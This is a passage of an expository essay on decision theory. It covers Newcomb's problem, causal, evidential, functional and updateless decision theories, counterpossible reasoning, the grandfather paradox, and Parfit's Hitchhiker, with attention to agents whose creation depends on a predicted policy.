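# Decision theory when an agent's existence depends on its own policy

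## Choosing a policy and supposing the impossible

Decision theory studies what it is rational for an agent to do, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should choose the available act with the highest expected value, which is the average of the act's possible payoffs, weighted by how likely they are. They disagree about how to work out the payoffs of an act the agent may never perform, because this requires supposing that the agent performs it, and there is more than one way to do that.

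In everyday choices, the different ways of evaluating an option give the same answer. They give different answers when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction. In some of these cases, the predictor is the agent's creator, who would not have made the agent if the prediction had been different. An agent who asks "what if I chose otherwise?" then seems to get the answer that it would not exist to make the choice. Whether that answer makes sense, and whether a theory that relies on it is consistent, depends on concepts that philosophers developed for Newcomb's problem, a simpler puzzle about two boxes.

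### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as follows. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has since left, so B is already either full or empty.

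| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. The agent cannot now change what is in B. Write *p* for the probability that B is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent usually gets only $1,000.

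Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that one had taken only B would indicate that B was full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore one-boxes and usually receives $1,000,000.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with two sentences that philosophers often use. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because we know that Kennedy was shot and we keep that fixed when we suppose that Oswald didn't do it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim, because it is about what would have happened if Oswald had decided differently. EDT agents suppose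 their own acts in the first way and CDT agents in the second.

The first way has a well-known drawback. In a second problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though giving it up would not remove the lesion. The CDT agent smokes, which seems sensible here.

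Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box and also smokes. Their proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), holds that an agent's way of deciding computes a mathematical function, the agent's decision function, which takes a situation and returns an action. An FDT agent chooses the output that would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere that function is computed or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, she reasons that if the function returns "one box", she takes one box and the predictor, who worked out what the function returns, has very probably filled B. If it returns "two boxes", B is very probably empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as the EDT agent's. Unlike the EDT agent, she smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision function.

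### Two calculators

All the reasoning in this section relies on the claim that a prediction made yesterday can depend on a decision made today, with no signal travelling backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, we can be fairly sure the other does too. They agree because both compute the same sum, which has only one answer, even though neither influences the other.

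This relation, in which two systems behave alike because both compute or model the same function, is called subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe the agreement as holding for logical rather than causal reasons. Correlation alone is not enough. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The dependence is weaker but still present when a cosmic ray might cause an error in one of the calculators, or when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent.

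The requirement of "modelling the same function" is looser than the calculators suggest. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows for a predictor who never studies the agent's reasoning but looks up her whereabouts in a reliable appointment book. The paper holds that the book's contents still depend on her decision function. By contrast, if a predictor goes by eye colour alone, and blue-eyed people mostly happen to take both boxes, the prediction does not depend on the function, and a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both. The paper adds that the prediction may have come before the agent was born. The definition of subjunctive dependence sets no limit on how early the predictor may act, so it does not rule out a predictor who is the agent's creator.

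### When the agent can see the million

Gary Drescher's variant differs only in that both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees the million in B. Should the agent still leave the $1,000 in A?

CDT and EDT agents each take both boxes, because they compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. The CDT agent reasons as she did before. The EDT agent switches from taking one box to taking both because she can already see what is in B, so her choice no longer gives her evidence about it. As Arbital points out, if she finds herself taking both boxes, she will conclude that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

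The FDT agent takes one box, even now. To see why, it helps to have the notion of a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. There are two possible observations here (B full, B empty) and two possible acts, so there are four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use give these expected values:

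| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

Nearly all the difference between policies comes from what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If her function returns "both" for that observation, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and left B empty. She gets the $1,001,000 only in the one case in a hundred where the predictor is wrong.

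This reasoning is peculiar because the agent's supposition conflicts with the observation that prompted it. She sees that the box is full, but when she asks what would happen if she took both boxes, she imagines a situation in which it is very probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this openly, and describe her as thinking that if her procedure for full boxes returned "both", her brain would most likely never run that procedure.

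Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the theory. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek, who favours CDT, counts it among FDT's highly counterintuitive verdicts, because the agent leaves behind money she can clearly see. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report he later made public, Schwarz also holds that the theory is wrong. Defenders reply that agents disposed to take the extra $1,000 hardly ever see a full box, so almost all the agents who face the temptation would resist it. Both sides can accept these facts, but they disagree about whether an agent who already sees the million should still care which dispositions tend to bring agents to that position.

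### The rule as a formula

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the expected value of an act *a* under FDT as

$$U_{\text{FDT}}(a)=\sum_{s\in S}P\big(s\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{FDT}(P,G)=a)\big)\;u(o[a,s])$$

and the agent takes the act for which this number is largest.

*S* is the set of states the world might be in, and *s* is one of them. In Newcomb's problem, the states are "B is full" and "B is empty". We write *o*[*a*, *s*] for the outcome when the agent does *a* in state *s*, and *u* is how much she values that outcome. The large sigma means that we calculate the product for each state and add the results.

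The remaining term, in the middle, is the probability of state *s* on the supposition that the agent's decision function returns *a*. *P* is the agent's set of probabilities. *G* is a graph, a diagram of what depends on what, with both causal links and logical links like the one between the calculators. FDT(*P*, *G*) is the decision function's output when its input is *P* and *G*. "Do" means that we set that output to *a*, change everything in the graph that depends on it to match, and leave the rest alone. For one-boxing and a full box, the probability is 0.99.

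The other two theories use nearly the same formula. CDT replaces do(FDT(*P*, *G*) = *a*) with do(Act = *a*), so the intervention sets the agent's bodily movement and leaves the predictor's past decision unchanged. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability *P*(*s* | *a*), with no intervention. The paper's slogan for the change it proposes is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

### Choosing before looking

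Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of a blog post by the programmer Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In its developed form, UDT is the rule that an agent should choose the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before observing anything, and then do what that policy prescribes for what she has observed.

In Dai's first example, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he pays her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent starts with $100, and the coin has come up heads. If she treats that as settled, she loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. An updateless agent compares policies. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the policy of paying leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. The policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way. Paying has the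 higher average, so she pays even though she knows the coin came up heads.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who chooses a policy can always choose to react to each observation as it comes, if that is the best policy, whereas an agent who only reacts to observations cannot always imitate the best policy. This is true, but "best" here means best by the probabilities held before the observation, and a person handing over her last $100 after the coin has landed may reasonably ask why she should still act on them.

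FDT is closely related to UDT. In the formula above, the FDT agent chooses one output at a time, for the observation she has actually made. Like a UDT agent, though, she does not use that observation to discard possibilities, which is why she could imagine an empty box while looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that also ranks whole policies. That version replaces *a* in the formula with a policy. Here, a "policy-level theory" means any theory that evaluates whole policies or decision functions instead of single acts. An agent following such a theory keeps giving weight to courses of events that her own evidence has ruled out, which raises the question of whether these include ones in which she does not exist.

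### A supposition that could not be true

To apply the formula, the agent supposes, for each act *a* in turn, that her decision function returns *a*. But a function is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs. If hers in fact returns "one box" for her situation, there is no possible world in which it returns "two boxes" for the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true is a counterpossible. "If 7 were even, it would be divisible by 2" is an example, and so is "if my decision function returned two boxes, B would be empty".

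This is harder than imagining an ordinary event that didn't happen. We have some idea of how to picture Oswald staying at home on the day Kennedy was shot, but it is impossible for a fixed decision function to give a different output for the same input. The difficulty arises in every decision, because an agent who compares two outputs of a fixed function is comparing one that it gives with one that it cannot give, without knowing at the outset which is which.

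Yudkowsky and Soares reject an alternative in which the agent asks what would have happened if she had used a different decision function. It is possible for her to have used a different one, but the predictor based the prediction on the function she actually has. If she imagines replacing that function, she must also imagine that everyone who modelled it got the new function's answers. She is then supposing, once again, that the old function gives outputs it cannot give.

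Kocurek thinks this is premature. He argues that the supposition is impossible only if we read "my decision function" as the name of one particular function. If we read it as "whichever function I turn out to use", the supposition is an ordinary contingent one, and he thinks FDT still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He adds that the second reading suits most people, who don't know what function they compute. The first reading may suit an artificial agent with access to its own source code, the kind of agent FDT's inventors had in mind, so Kocurek's proposal reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

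Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* also concedes that no full theory exists. Philosophers have proposed several partial theories, some of which use impossible worlds. FDT's inventors are optimistic because people seem to reason about impossibilities without a full theory. For example, mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction.

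The comparison helps up to a point. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false may be supposing something true. But an FDT agent who has finished her reasoning knows what her function returns. A better comparison for her is Fermat's last theorem, which has been proved. Yudkowsky and Soares mention it too, and suggest that if it were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties. That may be right, but it doesn't settle which other mathematical truths would also fail. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same question about algorithms. They ask exactly which laws of logic fail if an algorithm returns an output other than its actual one, and they admit that it is unclear whether such questions are even meaningful.

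In the two-box problems, it seems obvious what to imagine when an agent supposes that she takes both boxes. Her function returns "both", the predictor foresees it, and B is empty. The agent still exists and is $1,000 better off, so the formula has a payoff to work with. In another problem, the predictor is Prometheus, who creates only those agents he expects to take one box. An agent he has created considers taking both. Following the rule, she sets the output of her function to "both" and lets everything that depends on it change to match, including her own creation. The formula requires the value of *o*[*a*, *s*], the outcome of doing *a* in state *s*, but in this state she does not exist to do *a*. What should she conclude about an act if supposing that she chooses it implies that she was never created?

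## The grandfather paradox and when a loop through the past is contradictory

An agent who concludes that her creator would never have made her if she took both boxes seems to face the same problem as a time traveller who prevents his own birth. Stories about such travellers appear to require the same thing both to happen and not to happen. Philosophers have argued for half a century about where the fault in these stories lies, and we need to know that to tell whether the prediction cases share it.

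### Tim and his grandfather

The best-known version comes from a 1976 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. Tim hates his grandfather, who made the family fortune in munitions and died in bed in 1957. The fortune pays for a time machine, and Tim travels back to 1920 to kill him. He buys the best rifle he can find, practises for long hours and rents a room on Grandfather's daily route. One winter day in 1921, Grandfather, who has no children yet, walks past twenty yards from Tim's window.

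It seems that Tim can kill Grandfather. Lewis imagines a second sniper, Tom, who is not a time traveller and who waits down the street to shoot Grandfather's business partner. Nobody doubts that Tom can kill the partner, and Tim has the same rifle, the same skill and every other advantage that Tom has. But it also seems that Tim cannot kill Grandfather. If Grandfather dies in 1921, Tim's father is never born, so Tim is never born, and nobody is there to fire the rifle. Tim apparently both can and cannot kill Grandfather, and if time travel leads to that contradiction, perhaps time travel is impossible.

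Lewis replied that "can" means "can, given certain facts", and that the context determines which facts. Tim can kill Grandfather given the rifle, the training and the distance, but not given the further fact that Grandfather died in 1957. These claims conflict only if the set of facts changes partway through the argument. In 1921, Tim fails for some ordinary reason, such as a distracting noise or a loss of nerve.

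Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, his review for the fiftieth anniversary of Lewis's paper, agrees that "can" shifts in this way but thinks the puzzle survives without the shift. When people deliberate, they usually treat an action as an option only if they might succeed if they tried. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin argues that Tim would fail whatever he tried, because he would not be there unless Grandfather had survived. So in the sense that matters to an agent, Tim cannot kill Grandfather. Wasserman accepts this and asks what holds Tim back, since nothing interferes with his arm any more than with Tom's. He tentatively answers that part of having an ability is that using it would be compatible with one's own causal history. He compares this with the fact that nobody can know something without believing it, even though no force prevents them.

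The anniversary also prompted a special issue of the journal *Organon F*. Garrett and Joaquin (2026), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, describe critics who range from those who dispute details to those who think travel to the past is impossible. Garrett, in his own paper there, keeps Lewis's solution but thinks Lewis held the wrong fact fixed. He argues that the conditions of a traveller's own existence limit his abilities, but the record of what he did doesn't. Suppose a garden gate stood open all day on 1 May 1921, and Tim walks past it that day. We know that he won't close it, but he can, because he has hands and the gate has hinges. In the same way, the fact that nobody killed Grandfather in 1921 shows only that Tim won't kill him. Tim can't kill him because Grandfather's survival is causally necessary for Tim's existence.

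### A thousand failed assassins

In another version, the traveller goes back to kill her own infant self. Loewenstein (2022), in *Against the Standard Solution to the Grandfather Paradox*, imagines a thousand such travellers, all capable assassins facing helpless infants. Every one of them must fail. A single traveller might slip on a banana peel, but it seems inexplicable that all thousand would fail when nothing is in place to make them fail.

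Jenann Ismael answered this objection in 2003 by pointing out how we select the cases. If she considers only the times she tried and failed to reach her mother by telephone, she will unsurprisingly find that something went wrong every time. An adult who travels back to attack her infant self must have survived infancy, so describing her this way already limits us to failed attempts.

Loewenstein thinks the comparison fails, because any of those telephone calls could have gone through. She adds a similar time travel case, in which Ernie, who never had a bicycle as a child, travels back to give one to his younger self. He will fail. But if we hold fixed only what happened before his attempt, he might have succeeded, and then he would have grown up with a bicycle. His failure is ordinary bad luck that we happen to know about already. The infant-killer has no such alternative, because there is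 no possible history in which she succeeds and also grows up to make the attempt.

Nicholas Smith, in *On Lewis's Way Out*, thinks we should refuse to ask what stops the traveller. If someone asks why you didn't put your shoes in the cupboard instead of on the floor, you can answer that you were tired. If they ask why you didn't put your shoes both in the cupboard and not in the cupboard, there is nothing to explain, because they haven't described anything you could have done. Crushing a leaf that nobody crushed is contradictory in the same way, so there is nothing to explain when a traveller doesn't do it.

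Loewenstein (2026), in *Time Travel and the Limits of Logic*, argues against this kind of comparison. A painter who tries to make a chair both red all over and green all over will fail even if nothing interferes, because a red chair is already not green. Logic rules out the combination, while ordinary causes determine which colour the chair ends up. In Tim's case, logic seems to determine the outcome itself, since Grandfather has to live. It is as if logic required the painter to fail at painting the chair red, so that the paint ran out or something else stopped her every time she tried.

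One possible reply is that, in Tim's case too, logic rules out only the combination of Tim being there and Grandfather dying childless. If a stranger had shot Grandfather in 1920, there would have been no Tim and no puzzle. Loewenstein considers an objection along these lines and answers that, if Tim does attack, his attack still has to fail, and we still lack an explanation of why the causes produce that failure. She is right that the reply leaves this unexplained, but the disagreement is about whether a failure that had to happen needs a cause to bring it about. Nobody in the debate thinks that a consistent history could contain a traveller's successful attempt to undo his own existence.

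A theory can be consistent and still not be credible, as Huw Price points out in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, also from the special issue. In 1996 he endorsed Paul Horwich's argument that time travel is extremely improbable because it would need so many coincidences. He now accepts that this argument begs the question, because the coincidences are improbable only if we assume a world without time travel. However, the same defence would protect Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo argued that, on this view, a light stone tied to a heavy one would make a pair that had to fall both faster and slower than the heavy stone alone. An Aristotelian could reply that some accident would always spoil the experiment. Price concludes that time travel is consistent but that we still have good reason not to believe in it.

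Fernandes (2020), in *Freedom, Self-Prediction, and the Possibility of Time Travel*, shifts the question from what Tim can do to what he can reasonably deliberate about doing. Deliberation takes one from uncertainty about what one will do to a decision, so it has no purpose if one is already certain, on other grounds, that one won't do the act. Tim remembers his grandfather as an old man and may have brought photographs and family letters with him. If he believes this evidence, he is sure that he won't kill his grandfather, so he cannot reasonably deliberate about killing him. He may still be able to deliberate about pulling the trigger. Rational travellers would therefore rarely attempt such killings, and time travel would produce fewer strange coincidences than the example of the thousand assassins suggests.

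### A test for loops

The lecture notes *Free Will* call an act self-defeating if performing it would mean it never took place. We can check whether a story contains such an act by writing the story as equations and looking for values that satisfy them.

Let *C* be 1 if the agent exists and 0 if not. Let *A* be 1 if the agent kills his grandfather and 0 if he doesn't. A successful killer does it whenever he exists, so *A* = *C*. The killing prevents his own birth, so *C* = 1 − *A*. Putting these together gives

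$$C = 1 - C$$

If *C* is 1, the right-hand side is 0, and if *C* is 0, the right-hand side is 1. Neither value satisfies the equation, so the story is contradictory. This assumes that the killing prevents the birth, which Loewenstein notes it might not do in a world where grandfathers can come back from the dead.

If the traveller refrains, *A* is 0, so *C* = 1 − 0 = 1, and the story is consistent. The same is true if he fires and misses, because *A* is 1 only if he succeeds.

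Some loops have more than one solution. Suppose a traveller goes back and introduces his grandparents, who would never have met without him. He exists only if he makes the introduction, and he makes it whenever he exists, so *C* = *A* and *A* = *C*. Both values work, so there is a consistent history with the traveller and another without him, and the equations don't determine which one occurs. Lewis discussed a similar loop, in which a traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine and nobody ever works it out. He agreed that the loop as a whole has no explanation, but he didn't think this made it impossible, since most people already accept that the Big Bang, or the decay of a particular atom, has no explanation either.

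The test also applies to machines. In 1972, the philosopher John Earman described a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires the probe, the sensor detects it earlier and the switch prevents the firing. If the rocket doesn't fire the probe, the switch stays off and the rocket does fire it. Letting *F* be 1 if the rocket fires the probe and 0 if it doesn't, we get *F* = 1 − *F*. In a 2003 paper that Price quotes at length, Ismael correctly concludes that this shows the rocket can never work as designed, not that nobody could build it. However many times technicians tried to launch such rockets, something would break down on every attempt.

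The physicist David Deutsch gave the killer's equation a solution by letting *C* take each value with some probability. If *p* is the probability that *C* is 1, the equation becomes *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* is one half. Deutsch interprets this in terms of parallel histories, where the killer comes from one in which his grandfather lived and kills the grandfather in another. The half cannot mean that only one of these histories happened and we don't know which, because neither is consistent on its own. Deutsch's solution therefore removes the contradiction by giving up the single history that the original paradox assumed. Wasserman reports Lewis's general objection to parallel pasts, which is that a traveller to the past should arrive in the past he came from, and a parallel universe is somewhere else.

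### Predictions that the agent never hears

In the creation cases, a creator predicts an agent's policy and decides on that basis whether to make the agent. Call the rule he follows the creation rule, and write it as a function *f* that takes a policy *π* and returns 1 for "make the agent" or 0 for "don't". Then

$$C = f(\pi)$$

Because *C* appears only on the left of this equation, each policy gives a definite value of *C*. If the creator makes only agents who would take one box, then *f* returns 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and neither result is contradictory.

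If the agent's policy is to two-box, the creator foresees this and makes nobody, so *C* is 0. Nobody takes any boxes, and no contradiction follows. But with the killer, *C* = 0 leads to a contradiction. If there is no killer, there is no killing, so Grandfather lives, so there is a killer after all. The cases differ because a killing has to take place before it can have any effects, whereas a creator can respond to a policy that nobody ever carries out. He could work out the policy from a design on paper. Even if he never builds it, it is still a design for a two-boxer, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 even if nobody switches on a calculator.

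This still holds if the predictor is infallible. An infallible predictor's prediction cannot differ from the agent's act, but if he never creates the two-boxer, there is no act for the prediction to differ from. Infallibility rules out only the case in which the agent exists and takes both boxes.

An agent who exists, and who knows the creation rule and that her creator is infallible, can infer before deciding anything that she will take one box. Supposing that she takes both conflicts with her knowledge that she exists. But if she is willing to give up that fact, the rest of the supposition is consistent. It describes the uncreated branch, in which her creator never makes her.

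Her position is therefore more like Ernie's than the infant-killer's. Ernie knows that he never had a bicycle, so a history in which he gives himself one contradicts what he knows, but it is internally consistent. The two cases still differ in that somebody hands over a bicycle in Ernie's alternative history, whereas nobody takes any boxes in the uncreated branch. The test shows that this branch is consistent, but a decision theory must also specify its value to the agent.

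The test also does not solve the problem of counterpossibles, because it assumes we can set *π* to any value. That problem already arises in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where nobody's existence is at stake, so the loop does not cause it.

Fernandes's point about deliberation does carry over from time travel. An agent with an infallible creator has the same kind of evidence as Tim. She is certain, on grounds other than her own decision, that she won't take both boxes, so by Fernandes's condition she cannot reasonably deliberate about taking them. Fernandes also recommends evaluating claims about what would happen if an agent acted differently by holding fixed whatever she has evidence for independently of her decision. Here, that would mean holding the agent's existence fixed, so the branch in which she is never created would not be considered. Under updateless decision theory, she should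 not hold it fixed. Both procedures are consistent, but their defenders disagree about which is rational.

If the creator sometimes makes mistakes, even the conflict with the agent's evidence disappears. Suppose he is right 99% of the time. Then he creates one in a hundred of the two-boxers he considers, and an agent who exists cannot be certain that she isn't one of them. The creation rule now gives each policy a probability of creation instead of a yes or no. Every policy still has a definite value, and an agent who exists can take both boxes without contradiction.

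### Predictions that the agent hears

Contradictions return when the predictor has to tell the agent her prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when fed the prediction "green" and green when fed the prediction "red". A simple computer program can do this. Let *x* be the prediction, 1 for green and 0 for red. The box's response is 1 − *x*. A true prediction must equal the response, so *x* = 1 − *x*, which is the killer's equation again. If the predictor keeps her prediction to herself, the contradiction disappears and the box is easy to predict.

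This seems to be a problem for determinism. If the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later, then a predictor who knew enough about the past should be able to work out what the box will do, even if she has to announce the result. Ismael gives two reasons why she cannot. First, a collection of past events fixes a later one only if we add that there are no other events, because something further away might always interfere. A predictor inside the universe can keep gathering facts forever without learning that she has them all. Second, her prediction is one of the causes of what she is trying to predict, so she would have to predict her prediction, then revise it in light of that, and so on without end. Syrakos, an engineer, thinks the puzzle shows only that one cannot make a prediction while acting so as to disprove it.

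The opposite arrangement is also possible. If we ask an oracle what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. The equation is *x* = *x*, which every value satisfies. Ismael observes that such an oracle is therefore free to choose its answer.

A created agent can behave like the contrary box. Suppose a creator tells each new agent what he has predicted she will do, and one agent's policy is to take both boxes if he says "one" and one box if he says "both". The creator can know this policy, and his creation rule can assign it a definite *C*, but he cannot both create her and tell her truthfully what she will do. He has to say nothing, make a false prediction or not create her. If an agent's policy is instead to take one box whatever he says, he can create her and truthfully tell her "one".

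An agent who knows the creation rule can infer an infallible creator's prediction from her own existence, so creating her seems to announce it. This does not bring back the contradiction, even if a contrary agent would infer that he predicted one box and then take both. Her policy is still to take both boxes, so he would foresee this and not create her. The only agents who exist to infer the prediction are therefore those who will fulfil it.

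A small difference in the wording of a predictor's rule can determine whether a scenario is contradictory. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent *would* leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose an agent takes both boxes if she sees B full and only B if she sees it empty. Under this rule, B is empty and she takes only the empty box, which is foolish but consistent. Suppose instead that the predictor fills B if and only if the agent *will in fact* take only B. If B is full, she takes both, so B should have been empty. If B is empty, she takes only B, so it should have been full. No infallible predictor could follow this second rule with this agent.

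Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy have built a form of game theory on the assumption that the players predict each other perfectly and would still have done so if they had chosen differently. They discard any outcome that the players would prevent if it were predicted. A small game shows how this works. Peter can stop, which gives both players nothing, or pass the move to Mary. Mary can then share, which gives them 1 each, or grab, which gives her 2 and Peter −1.

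In standard game theory, players reason backwards from the last move. Mary would grab, so Peter stops, and both get nothing. In the theory of perfect prediction, we check whether each outcome could still happen if the players foresaw it. If Peter foresaw Mary grabbing, he would stop and she would never get to move, so we rule that outcome out. Passing the move then leads to sharing, which Peter prefers to stopping. He passes, Mary shares, and the prediction that they would do so is correct. Fourny and his colleagues prove that in finite games where players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes, exactly one outcome remains after this procedure. They also prove that no other outcome is better for all the players.

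The obvious objection is that Mary would get more by grabbing, since Peter has already passed when her turn comes. According to the theory, though, she would not have had a turn if she were going to grab. The same dispute arises over the agent who can see the million, and in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him afterwards. Crossing out the outcome keeps the theory consistent, but a causal decision theorist would not accept it as a reason for Mary to share when she can see that it is her turn.

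The table sets out how the cases fare under the test. Here *x* is the announced prediction and *f* is the creation rule.

| Case | Equation | Consistent solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Time travel, successful killer | *C* = 1 − *C* | None, unless *C* is 1 with probability one half |
| Hidden prediction, infallible | *C* = *f*(*π*) | One for every policy |
| Prediction announced to an existing agent who does the opposite | *x* = 1 − *x* | None, if the prediction has to be true |
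| Hidden prediction, fallible | Probability that *C* = 1 depends on *π* | A definite probability for every policy |

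## Parfit's Hitchhiker, the termite letter and situations that a policy rules out

A policy can rule out a situation without ruling out the agent's existence. If the predictor is infallible, an agent who would take both transparent boxes on seeing the million will never see it, but she still exists and can collect $1,000. Such cases are easier to think about than those in which her creator never makes her, but in both it is unclear what it means to have a policy for a situation that the policy makes impossible.

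### The price of a lift

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city if she agrees to give him $1,000 from a cash machine there. He has no way to make her pay once they arrive, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent counts her death as a loss of $1,000,000. Should she pay once she has reached the city?

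A CDT agent doesn't pay, because she is already safe and paying would gain her nothing. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is in the city, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there.

The FDT agent compares her expected loss under each policy. If she would pay, the driver believes her 99 times in 100 and she loses $1,000. The other time, he wrongly takes her for a liar and she dies. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If she would refuse, he detects this 99 times in 100 and she dies, and the other time he rescues her and she pays nothing. Her expected loss is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. So she pays. Paying has the lower expected loss whenever the driver is right more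 than about 50.03% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent boxes problem with a different story. We can check this by adding $1,001,000 to every payoff. Reaching the city and paying is then worth $1,000,000, reaching it and refusing is worth $1,001,000, and dying in the desert is worth $1,000. These are the payoffs of someone who faces the transparent boxes and takes both if B is empty. Yet many people think that one should pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because one story draws attention to the money left behind and the other to a death in the desert. Cheating someone who has just saved your life also seems wrong in a way that taking a box doesn't. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording are weak evidence. That seems right, but it also weakens the support FDT gets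 from the popularity of paying, since people may be paying out of gratitude.

Another of their arguments doesn't rely on intuitions about the driver. A CDT agent in the desert would gladly sign a binding contract to pay if offered one. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act as though one had. Some causal decision theorists reject this step and accept that a rational agent may want to be bound to do something that will be irrational when the time comes. Schwarz takes a similar view of the transparent boxes, holding that it is irrational to take only one box while granting that people who do so nearly always leave richer.

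### What would a refuser do in town?

Now suppose that the driver is infallible. The sums are simpler, because a payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses $1,000,000, but the driver's prediction is harder to explain. He has to predict what the traveller would do in town, and he never takes refusers there. If she is a refuser, he seems to be predicting what she would do in a situation that cannot occur.

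Chris Leong raised this puzzle in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a refuser is in town. She must pay, because the infallible driver only brings people who pay, but she also must not pay, because she is a refuser. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). "A refuser in town would refuse" is therefore no better supported than "a refuser in town would pay", and the driver has no basis for predicting what she would do. A wiki entry, *Perfect Predictor*, calls such situations "conditionally consistent", meaning consistent for agents with some policies and contradictory for agents with others.

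The consistency test for creation cases treated a creator's decision as a function of the agent's policy. That assumes an answer to this puzzle, because the policy must then specify what the agent would do in a situation it may never be in.

One way out is to let the driver make rare mistakes. Leong imagines a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up everybody if the number is 1, and predicts perfectly otherwise. Even if the driver has drawn 120, we can easily imagine that he drew 1, in which case a refuser would be in town and would refuse. With this driver, a payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses $999,900 on average. As the mistakes become rarer, the refuser's average loss approaches the $1,000,000 that a refuser loses with an infallible driver.

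Leong worries that an agent may reasonably want to treat an infallible predictor differently from a very slightly fallible one. Suppose a traveller's policy is to pay infallible drivers but not fallible ones. An infallible driver ought to pick her up. But if he works out what she would do by imagining that he is slightly fallible, he will wrongly conclude that she wouldn't pay him, and leave her to die.

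The driver could instead pick up a traveller only if it is logically coherent to put her in town. Leong couldn't find a clear meaning for this test. If the situation is impossible, a commitment not to pay in it seems to commit the traveller to nothing. Saying that she commits herself to making the situation impossible doesn't help, because if she is ever in it, it was possible. Since everything is true in a contradictory situation, all such situations look the same, so her policy could hardly differ between them.

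### Responses to inputs that never occur

His own solution is to replace the situation with an input. A decision procedure takes in information and returns an act, and it can do so even if the information is false. For example, a chess program will usually return a move even from a position that no legal game could reach, because the position is all it needs.

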